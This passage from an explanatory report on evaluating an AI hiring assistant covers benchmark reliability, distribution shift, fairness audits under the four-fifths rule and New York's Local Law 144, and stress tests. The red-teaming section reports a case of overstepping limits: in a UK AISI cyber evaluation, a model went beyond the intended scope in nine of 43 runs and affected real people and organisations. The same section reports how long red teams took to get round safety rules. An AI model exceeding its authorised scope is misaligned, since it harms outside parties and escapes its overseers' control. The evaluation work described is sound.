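|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The real scores are higher than those in the last column because errors cluster on certain questions, as they did on tau-bench. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

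Failures seldom affected a whole family. In most of the families where a top-12 model failed at all, it failed on only one variant, and different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three produced 11 in total. A test that used only one variant from each family could easily have missed these failures.

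The 86% is not an error rate for everyday use, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model on a trial panel got wrong. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which makes the comparison between models fairer but does not make the questions typical. There is also no human figure comparable to the 86%, because nobody had to answer four versions of a question four times each. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

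The supermarket chain's assistant mostly reads text, so the results on text are more relevant to the chain than the overall score. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. Extra reasoning also helped much more with text and symbols than with images. At the higher reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

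### Reliability in agents

An agent can be accurate on average and still be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, using twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs |
| Robustness | 3 | Accuracy after paraphrases, format changes or tool faults, divided by the original accuracy |
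| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

The metric for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. It equals 1 if the agent gets the same result on every run of each task, even if it always fails, and 0 if it succeeds on half the runs of each task.

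The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, left after the team dropped 24 that earlier researchers had found to contain errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under the original conditions.

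Accuracy rose steadily over those two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Format changes and tool faults did little harm to most models, though the tool-fault result is less impressive because the test was mild. Paraphrasing did more harm on GAIA, where several models lost considerable accuracy, but most of the leading models handled it well on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited harm to an airline agent because it has few possible actions, whereas an agent searching the web may start in the wrong direction and continue.

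The finding about overall reliability depends partly on how the team built the score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately so that good averages cannot hide rare disasters. Consistency includes whether the agent takes the same steps in the same order, which may matter to an auditor, but the chain may not care which policy document its assistant opens first. The paraphrase results are easier to interpret, although there are only 26 airline tasks, so each is worth almost 4 points, and the team used only one scaffold for each benchmark.

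Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents still need separate reliability metrics. Some people object that these will become unnecessary as models improve, since a model that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that agents are far from it. Kelly and colleagues' results support using separate metrics even when accuracy is close to perfect. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29 points on the strict measure.

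### Requests from other times and places

Variants that researchers write may not resemble the changes a deployed system encounters. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real requests instead in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took English conversations from WildChat, a collection of one million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, and grouped them by date, location, how early the user began using the service and how often they used it.

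Small models were trained on one part of the data and tested on another, in 192 combinations. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the same kind of requests as the test, and chose the better answer.

| Change between training and test | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | 44% | 37% |
| Different type of user | about 87% | 2% |
| Different location | 88% | 1% |

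The study's headline figure, an "average loss" of 73%, is the average share of these contests that a model lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. A model can lose most of its contests by small margins and still give useful answers.

The gap between the rows also needs careful interpretation. In the tests across time, both models could learn from the same early months, so their training was more alike than in the other tests, where they learned from separate groups. Some frequent users also sent the same template repeatedly, so training a rival on their requests may have meant training it on near-copies of the test. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the much larger one behind the recruitment assistant.

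The study gives stronger evidence that real requests change. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, random samples of the requests scored 0.96 against each other. Samples from different periods averaged 0.54, and samples from different locations about 0.05. In a smaller set that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later requests tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format.

A model's performance also depends on when its training text was written. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models trained on one year's text did better on text from nearby years than from distant ones. Their performance fell more on later text than on earlier text, which is a problem for deployed systems because they always face later text.

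### Which variants should count

Many variants in robustness tests never occur in use. If applicants don't write their sentences in a strange order, a failure on reordered sentences doesn't harm the chain, and a low average score may lead it to reject a good assistant. This objection is particularly strong when researchers chose the questions because models fail on them.

The weights can come from real traffic. Rabanser and colleagues say organisations can weight or leave out parts of their framework to suit the deployment, and the same approach works for individual variants. Suppose the chain adds questions that mix English and Polish to its earlier test, and the assistant gets half of them right. The chain then reads a random sample of applicants' messages to see how common each variant is.

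| Version | Accuracy | Share of real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 76% |
| With spelling mistakes | 86% | 12% |
| In informal English | 84% | 10% |
| Mixing English and Polish | 50% | 2% |
| With sentences in another order | 88% | 0% |

The average is about 80% with equal weights and 88% with weights from the sample. The second figure is a better estimate of how often applicants get a correct answer.

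The weighted average should not replace the separate rows. If 10,000 people write to the chain, 200 of them mix the two languages, and about 100 of those 200 get a wrong answer. The sample also leaves out people who gave up on the assistant before sending a message, and its weights will go out of date as applicants change. Past traffic is even less useful for predicting what adversaries will send, because they may try something new.

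The chain should choose the number of repeated runs in the same way. An applicant who asks a question once cares about accuracy on a single try. If eight applicants ask the same question, the eight-run figure is the chance that all of them get the right answer. For application scores, the chain would do better to submit the same application several times and check whether its score ever crosses the interview cut-off. A recruiter who reads every application can correct some of that variation, but if the assistant rejects people by itself, one low score is enough to deny someone an interview.

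## Fairness audits: how outcomes and errors differ between groups

A fairness audit compares a system's outcomes or errors across groups of people. One low score can keep an applicant from getting an interview, so the chain needs to know whether some groups get low scores more often than others. Anyone who orders an audit has to decide six things.

| Part | The chain's choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an application scores above the interview cut-off |
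| Groups | Men and women |
| Measure | The share of each group that passes |
| Threshold | The lower share should be at least 80% of the higher one |
| Data | Last month's 300 applications |
| Auditor | A statistician from outside the company |

A different choice in any row can change the audit's conclusion. For example, if the chain audits job offers instead of scores, the result also depends on what recruiters did with the scores.

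### Sixty men and twenty women

Suppose 200 men and 100 women applied, and the assistant passed 60 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. Auditors divide the lower rate by the higher one to get the impact ratio, which is 0.67 here.

In US employment practice, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a warning sign under the "four-fifths rule", which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treated a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces civil rights law at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

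The auditor also has to ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the assistant really passed men and women at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 80 out of 300, or 26.7%. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.267 × 0.733 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

The observed 10-point difference is about 1.85 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

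The auditor can report that the assistant passed women at two-thirds of the men's rate in this sample, but that 300 applications are too few to tell whether the gap would persist with more data. The 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.43 to 1.04, which includes both a severe disparity and none. The auditor should not report that the assistant is fair or, because the calculation ignores qualifications, that it discriminates. Under the guidelines, a large gap based on small numbers may not amount to adverse impact. The next step is to collect more data, since with twice as many applications and the same rates, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

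Large samples can produce the opposite disagreement. If the assistant passes 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio is an acceptable 0.90, but a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. At the men's rate, 300 more women would have passed. An auditor should report both the ratio and the significance test.

The rule's official standing has weakened. In June 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from its rules for federal hiring. The EEOC has sent its own plan to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City's audit law still uses the rule's arithmetic, and auditors still apply it out of habit.

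### Selection rates, error rates and predictive value

Other measures of fairness depend on whether the decisions were right. In the table, a strong applicant is one who would do the job well.

| Measure | Formula for each group | What equality between groups means |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Applicants who pass ÷ all applicants | Everyone has the same chance of passing |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Strong applicants who fail ÷ all strong applicants | Strong applicants have the same chance of failing |
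| False-positive rate (FPR) | Weak applicants who pass ÷ all weak applicants | Weak applicants have the same chance of passing |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Strong applicants who pass ÷ all who pass | A pass is equally good evidence that someone is strong |

"Equal error rates" usually means that both the FNR and the FPR are equal. Predictive value is another name for precision.

The chain can calculate selection rates from its own records. To calculate predictive value, it has to know how well the people who passed do the job, which it learns only about those it hires. Error rates are harder to calculate because the chain would have to know how many strong applicants it turned away. It could estimate this by interviewing a random sample of people who scored below the cut-off, and perhaps hiring some of them, but few employers would want to pay for that.

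### Why the measures conflict

Even an employer with perfect information could not satisfy every measure. The reason is the base rate, p, which is the share of strong applicants in a group. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) shows that the rates obey an identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N applicants, pN are strong, and pN(1 − FNR) of those pass. For each strong applicant who passes, (1 − PPV)/PPV weak ones pass. The FPR is the number of weak applicants who pass divided by the total number of weak applicants, (1 − p)N.

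Suppose two groups of 100 have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the assistant has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Strong applicants who pass | 40 | 16 |
| Weak applicants who pass | 10 | 4 |
| PPV | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| FNR | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| FPR | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

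The selection rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, so the impact ratio is 0.4. A weak applicant is also four times as likely to pass in group A as in group B. But strong applicants have the same chance of passing in both groups, and an applicant who passes is equally likely to be strong in either group.

The chain can change which of the PPV, FNR and FPR differ between the groups, but it can make all three equal only if the base rates are equal or the assistant makes no mistakes. If it requires a PPV of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 in both groups, group A's FNR must rise to 0.8 under the identity. The chain would then reject 40 of the 50 strong applicants in group A, compared with 4 of the 20 in group B.

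Using a separate cut-off for each group can bring their error rates closer together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30% and the score is calibrated, meaning that the same score implies the same probability in both groups.

| | First group | Second group, same cut-off | Second group, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
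| Cut-off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| FPR | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| FNR | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| PPV | 73.1% | 68.5% | about 54% |

The last PPV follows from Chouldechova's identity. With the lower cut-off, nearly half of the people who pass in the second group are false positives. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers from using different cut-off scores based on race or sex.

### Who argues for which measure

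In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC, defends the legal doctrine behind comparing selection rates. She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Under the doctrine, unequal rates are a reason to ask the employer whether the device meets that standard, but equal rates are not required. The Justice Department objects that employers who fear a bad ratio will start choosing people by race. A sharp threshold such as 0.8 does create that temptation, although an employer can also respond by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job.

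The best-known argument for equal error rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as White defendants. The tool's maker replied that its scores were about equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova's identity shows how both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates. Yet in the 2017 version of the paper, Chouldechova found that the gap in false positives persisted among defendants with similar criminal records, so it was not due only to defendants with long records.

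Some critics think equal error rates are the wrong measure of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) describes a hypothetical tool that predicts from people's strides whether they are tall. Men are taller on average, so the tool wrongly labels a larger share of short men as tall than of short women. Yet a given score is no more likely to be wrong for a man than for a woman. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a developer can sometimes lower a group's false-positive rate by making worse predictions about its members. A court that relies on those predictions would then detain people partly by chance instead of detaining the riskiest.

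These arguments apply only partly to hiring, where a false positive is a weak applicant who gets an interview, and that does the applicant very little harm. False negatives harm applicants more, because they reject strong ones. Strong applicants therefore have good reason to care about the FNR, while the chain cares more about PPV. The chain will probably have to start with selection rates, because it can measure them, and check a small sample of rejected applicants for unequal false negatives.

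### Changing only the name

Selection rates can show a gap without showing its cause. In the example, more of the men may have worked in shops. A name-swap audit rules out this explanation by submitting the same application twice and changing only the name or another marker of group membership.

Economists first used the method on human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tried a similar design on fourteen language models. They built four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the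 other a distinctively White name. Each model played a hiring manager and considered one candidate at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers turned off randomness in the models' word choice.

Only pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, said yes only to the White candidate in 953 pairs and only to the Black candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain so uneven a split:

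χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The table gives results for six of the models. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names.

| Model | Yes to White candidate only | Yes to Black candidate only | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
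| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, even after a correction for testing fourteen models. In the gender test, ten of the twelve later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes to the later stages of training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model.

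Most of these gaps are far too small to break the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo selected 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio by race was about 0.98. Only Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women breaks it, with a ratio of about 0.79. Comparisons with human recruiters also need care, because overall selection rates differ. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6 points in a later field experiment at 108 large US companies. But employers in the 2004 study called back so few people that a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names, while GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.1 points was a relative difference of about 2%.

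An average gap near zero can also hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 12%. It recommended interviews for only 13% of candidates, so in roughly 60% of the pairs where anyone got an interview, the other, identically qualified candidate did not. Some of these differences may come from variation between runs, which remains even with randomness switched off. The study didn't measure that variation because it had no pairs in which both candidates had the same name.

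The results also depend on how testers pose the question. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews earlier name-swap studies, whose findings differ by model, country and group. It also cites an audit in which ties and the order of the candidates mattered about as much as the demographic effects under study. The chain should therefore run the test on its own assistant, as with benchmarks.

Even if a name-swap test finds no difference, the assistant may still put many women at a disadvantage by marking applicants down for gaps in employment. Only comparing real outcomes for men and women would reveal this.

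### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers may use a covered tool only if it has been audited within the past year. A tool is covered if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions. If the supermarket chain had stores in New York and its recruiters relied mainly on the score, it would need an audit every year.

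The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each of two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the fourteen combinations of the two, 23 in all. Each ratio compares a group with the most successful group in its set. The auditor must also report how many people had an unknown sex or race. Nobody may audit the tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they have a financial interest in its vendor or the employer. The employer must publish a summary on its website.

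The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure, though it may then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

For tools that give scores, as the recruitment assistant does, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells such audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1.00. If the chain interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, 4% of women and 16% of men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

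*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule also leaves much to the auditor, including how to access the tool and interpret the evidence. An employer that contributes its own data may share an audit with other employers that use the same tool. Sharing spreads the cost, but the pooled ratios may combine results from companies with quite different cut-offs.

### What the published audits contain

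Few employers publish audit reports or notices telling applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* describes a search of 391 employers' websites in late 2023 by 155 students, who spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer may not be using such tools or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

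The published reports may also show better results than audits as a whole. *Null Compliance* found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search for reports began.

Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set, 116 audits published by November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is a share of audits, while the earlier finding is a share of ratios, so the two differ less than they appear to. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one that did. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially if it comes from a small group.

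Some of the audits had more basic faults. Employers may use invented test data when they have too few real applications, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In some of these, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results did not measure the tool. Audits are required every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools.

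Enforcement was weak in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026, it had more money and staff and was enforcing more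 aggressively in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500. *Null Compliance* argues that publishing can cost an employer more than the fines. A bad ratio on a public website gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. This may be why a lawyer would advise an employer not to publish, particularly when the city rarely checks.

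### Why small groups and missing data cost more

Some ratios in the city's own worked example are based on very few people. The ratio for women is 0.98, and the lowest for any racial category is 0.84. The lowest for any combination of race and sex is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable ratios but also means that the smallest groups get the least scrutiny. In *Null Compliance*, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous people.

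The alternative is to collect far more data. Suppose the chain wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the selection rate from 30% to 24%, which is exactly four-fifths of 30%. It needs about 400 applicants from the smaller group, even if the other group is very large. If the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants, the chain needs about 20,000 applications. If women are half of that group and the chain wants to study them separately, it needs about 40,000.

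Name-swap audits avoid the shortage of applicants because testers can create as many as they like, but testing more groups still takes more work. Gao and colleagues scored 48,048 profiles per model for race and 96,096 when they added gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) covers eight combinations of race and gender, with 40 first names for each so that the result does not depend on a few unusual names.

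Missing demographic data can undo an audit of any size. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. The researchers calculated how far this could shift each result by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. If x people are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

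selected/(applicants + x) and (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

In the chain's example, 20 of 100 women passed. If another 50 applicants had not given their sex and all were women, the women's pass rate could be anywhere from 20/150 (if none of the 50 passed) to 70/150 (if all did), and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions, but only 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

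The chain can reduce the problem by asking every applicant for the information, storing it securely and keeping it away from the people and software that score applications. Some applicants will still refuse. US employers may also lose a shared set of racial and ethnic categories. New York's rule takes its categories from a federal workforce report, and in December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring that report, according to the Associated Press article *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026).

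A smaller employer can combine several years of applications to get enough people in each group, but only if the assistant stayed the same throughout. If the developer replaced the model halfway, the combined ratio mixes results from both versions and doesn't describe either one.

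## Stress tests: how a system fails under severe conditions

A stress test puts a system under severe or rare conditions to find out where it fails and what happens when it does. Testers start with a failure they fear, such as the recruitment assistant rejecting people whose CVs it never read. They then create conditions severe enough to cause it, often by increasing the severity until the system fails. An average over ordinary applications would not reveal such a failure, because it doesn't happen on most days.

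### Spelling mistakes and a deadline-day surge

Robustness tests also change inputs or conditions, so they can be hard to tell apart from stress tests. Suppose the chain submits misspelt applications at the normal rate of about two an hour and measures how much the scores change. This is a robustness test because the assistant receives applications with spelling mistakes every week, and the chain wants to know how much those mistakes worsen its performance.

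Suppose applications for Christmas jobs arrive at 200 an hour on the last day to apply, and the document reader, the software that extracts text from CVs, starts to fail. The reader can make 240 attempts an hour, and the assistant retries each failed attempt immediately until it succeeds. If a share f of attempts fails at random, each application needs 1/(1 − f) attempts on average.

| Applications per hour | Attempts that fail | Attempts needed per hour | Can the reader keep up? |
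|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | Yes |
| 200 | 0% | 200 | Yes |
| 200 | 10% | 222 | Yes |
| 200 | 20% | 250 | No |
| 200 | 50% | 400 | No |

At 200 applications an hour, the queue keeps growing if more than one in six attempts fails, since 200/(1 − 1/6) = 240. If the assistant waits ten minutes for the text and then scores the application as if the CV were blank, applicants start to get scores of 0 after about 15 minutes when half the attempts fail. When 20% fail, this takes about four hours, so a one-hour test would miss the problem.

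The assistant can cope with a surge or a faulty reader, but not both at once, so the chain has to test them together. The chain could also measure the average drop in accuracy during the surge, which would be a robustness result. The stress test finds the assistant's breaking point and how it fails beyond it. In this case, the findings suggest that sending unread applications to a recruiter instead of scoring them would be a cheap fix.

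### The main kinds of stress test

| Kind | Example for the chain | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-case or scenario test | Applicants whose work permits expire before the job starts | Failure rate in that situation |
| Load test | More and more applications per hour | The load at which waits or errors pass a limit |
| Tool-failure test | A document reader that times out or returns the wrong CV | Failure rate at each level of faults, and the kinds of failure |
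| Red teaming | People who try to get one applicant's details out of the assistant | A list of faults, and the effort it took to find them |

Rare-case tests are necessary because random samples contain few rare cases. If one application in 1,000 involves an expiring permit, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one. Testers collect difficult situations from complaints, past mistakes and experienced recruiters, write many versions of each, and decide on the right response with someone who knows the rules. A scenario test covers a sequence of events in the same way, such as a change in the pay policy while an applicant is halfway through a conversation. The failure rate from either test applies only to the situation tested. If the assistant mishandles 20% of applications with expiring permits, that is about one in 5,000 of all applications.

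In a load test, testers raise the number of requests in stages and hold each stage long enough for queues to build up. They record errors and waiting times, usually including the wait that 95% of requests stay under, because an average can hide a few very long waits. They should also score the answers, since a system may stay fast by retrieving fewer documents. They end the test when a measure crosses a preset limit, then reduce the load to see whether the system recovers.

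Tool-failure tests come from ordinary software engineering. Netflix deliberately broke parts of its live systems to check that its service would keep running, a practice engineers call chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents.

Testers can raise the fault rate gradually to find an agent's breaking point. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that raises the chance of a fault at each tool step from 0 to 50% in ten-point increments, and treats 40% and 50% as high stress. The risk accumulates over a run, so even at the 10% setting, an agent that takes five steps has a 41% chance of meeting at least one fault. At the 50% setting, the chance is 97%. A separate test replaces a correct tool result with a plausible wrong one, which is harder for an agent to handle because there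 is no error message.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults they injected on real problem reports. They collected 57,240 discussions from public projects that connect models to tools, and used GPT-4o to identify and classify the failures. They then injected faults in the same proportions, with 71% error messages, 19% wrong or malformed content, and 10% delays or missing replies. Two models ran 25 tasks in three scaffolds, with and without faults, for 1,350 runs in total.

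Under faults, a model judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished at least 88% of their runs in every combination of model and scaffold, so the faults mostly damaged the quality of finished work. That may be worse for the chain than a crash, because a recruiter would notice if the assistant stopped working but might not notice a score based on half a CV.

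The fall is much larger than in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, where tool faults did little harm to most models but reached agents on only about 2% of calls. In this experiment, 91% of the fault mix was permanent, so those faults recurred on every later call of the same kind, and some tasks were probably impossible for any agent. Iannillo and colleagues also note that people are more likely to report persistent faults than brief ones. The score of 3.23 therefore doesn't reliably predict performance in a normal week.

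The larger of the two models did no better under faults than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance. Both belong to OpenAI's gpt-oss family of downloadable models, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or other models search for harmful behaviour and change their approach as they learn how the system responds. The organisation first decides what counts as harm and which parts of the system the team may use. The team records each fault in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Developers then fix what they can, and the team tries again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this adversarial search as stress-testing, alongside fixed tests for known risks and monitoring during training and use.

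The number of faults a team finds depends on its skill, time and access, so the effort needed to find a fault is a more useful way to compare systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, timed how long its red team took to find a general way round a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system the institute tested still had some weakness.

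Severe tests can also harm people outside the test. In one AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was standard for them at the time, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The chain should likewise run its surge on a separate copy of the assistant, with invented applicants and no way to send emails.

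### Equal scores, different failures

Machine-learning researchers also use "stress test" more broadly, for a test of a specific requirement that an average score can miss, even if the conditions are not severe. An influential source of this usage is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They describe three types:

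- A stratified test divides the data into groups and compares performance between them, as a fairness audit does.
- A shifted test uses data that differs from the training data in a chosen way, as many robustness tests do.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output responds as it should, as a name-swap audit does.

The researchers trained many versions of the same kind of model, varying only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training. The versions did about equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then stress-tested them.

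| Models | Stress test |
|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | Pixelated, blurred and otherwise degraded pictures |
| 10 models that detect eye disease | Retinal photographs grouped by camera type, including a type absent from training |
| 100 language models | Sentences that differ in gender or occupation |
| 15 models that predict kidney injury | Hospital records with altered times of day |

In each case, the versions differed much more under stress than on the ordinary test. The image classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and 2.4 points on pixelated ones.

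D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, which means that the same training process can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but work in different ways. One kidney model might rely on blood results while another relies partly on the hour at which staff ordered the test. The second may do worse if a hospital changes its routine, but a buyer can't tell that from the ordinary test scores.

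These were small models by current standards, each trained for one job. Few organisations could afford to train a large language model 50 times, so there is much less direct evidence about how much underspecification affects the model behind the recruitment assistant. The advice to choose stress tests that match the intended use still applies. If the chain is worried about incomplete CVs, for example, it would test the assistant on incomplete CVs.

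### Medical questions without the pictures

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied this broader kind of stress test to six large models that can read text and images. The Microsoft Research team feared that models were scoring well on medical benchmarks without using the scans and photographs, so it removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%, still far above chance. On questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*, it fell only from 87% to 83%, so many of those questions were probably answerable from the text alone.

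The researchers then selected 175 questions that, according to clinicians, nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% right.

| Model | Correct without the image | Correct with the image |
|---|---|---|
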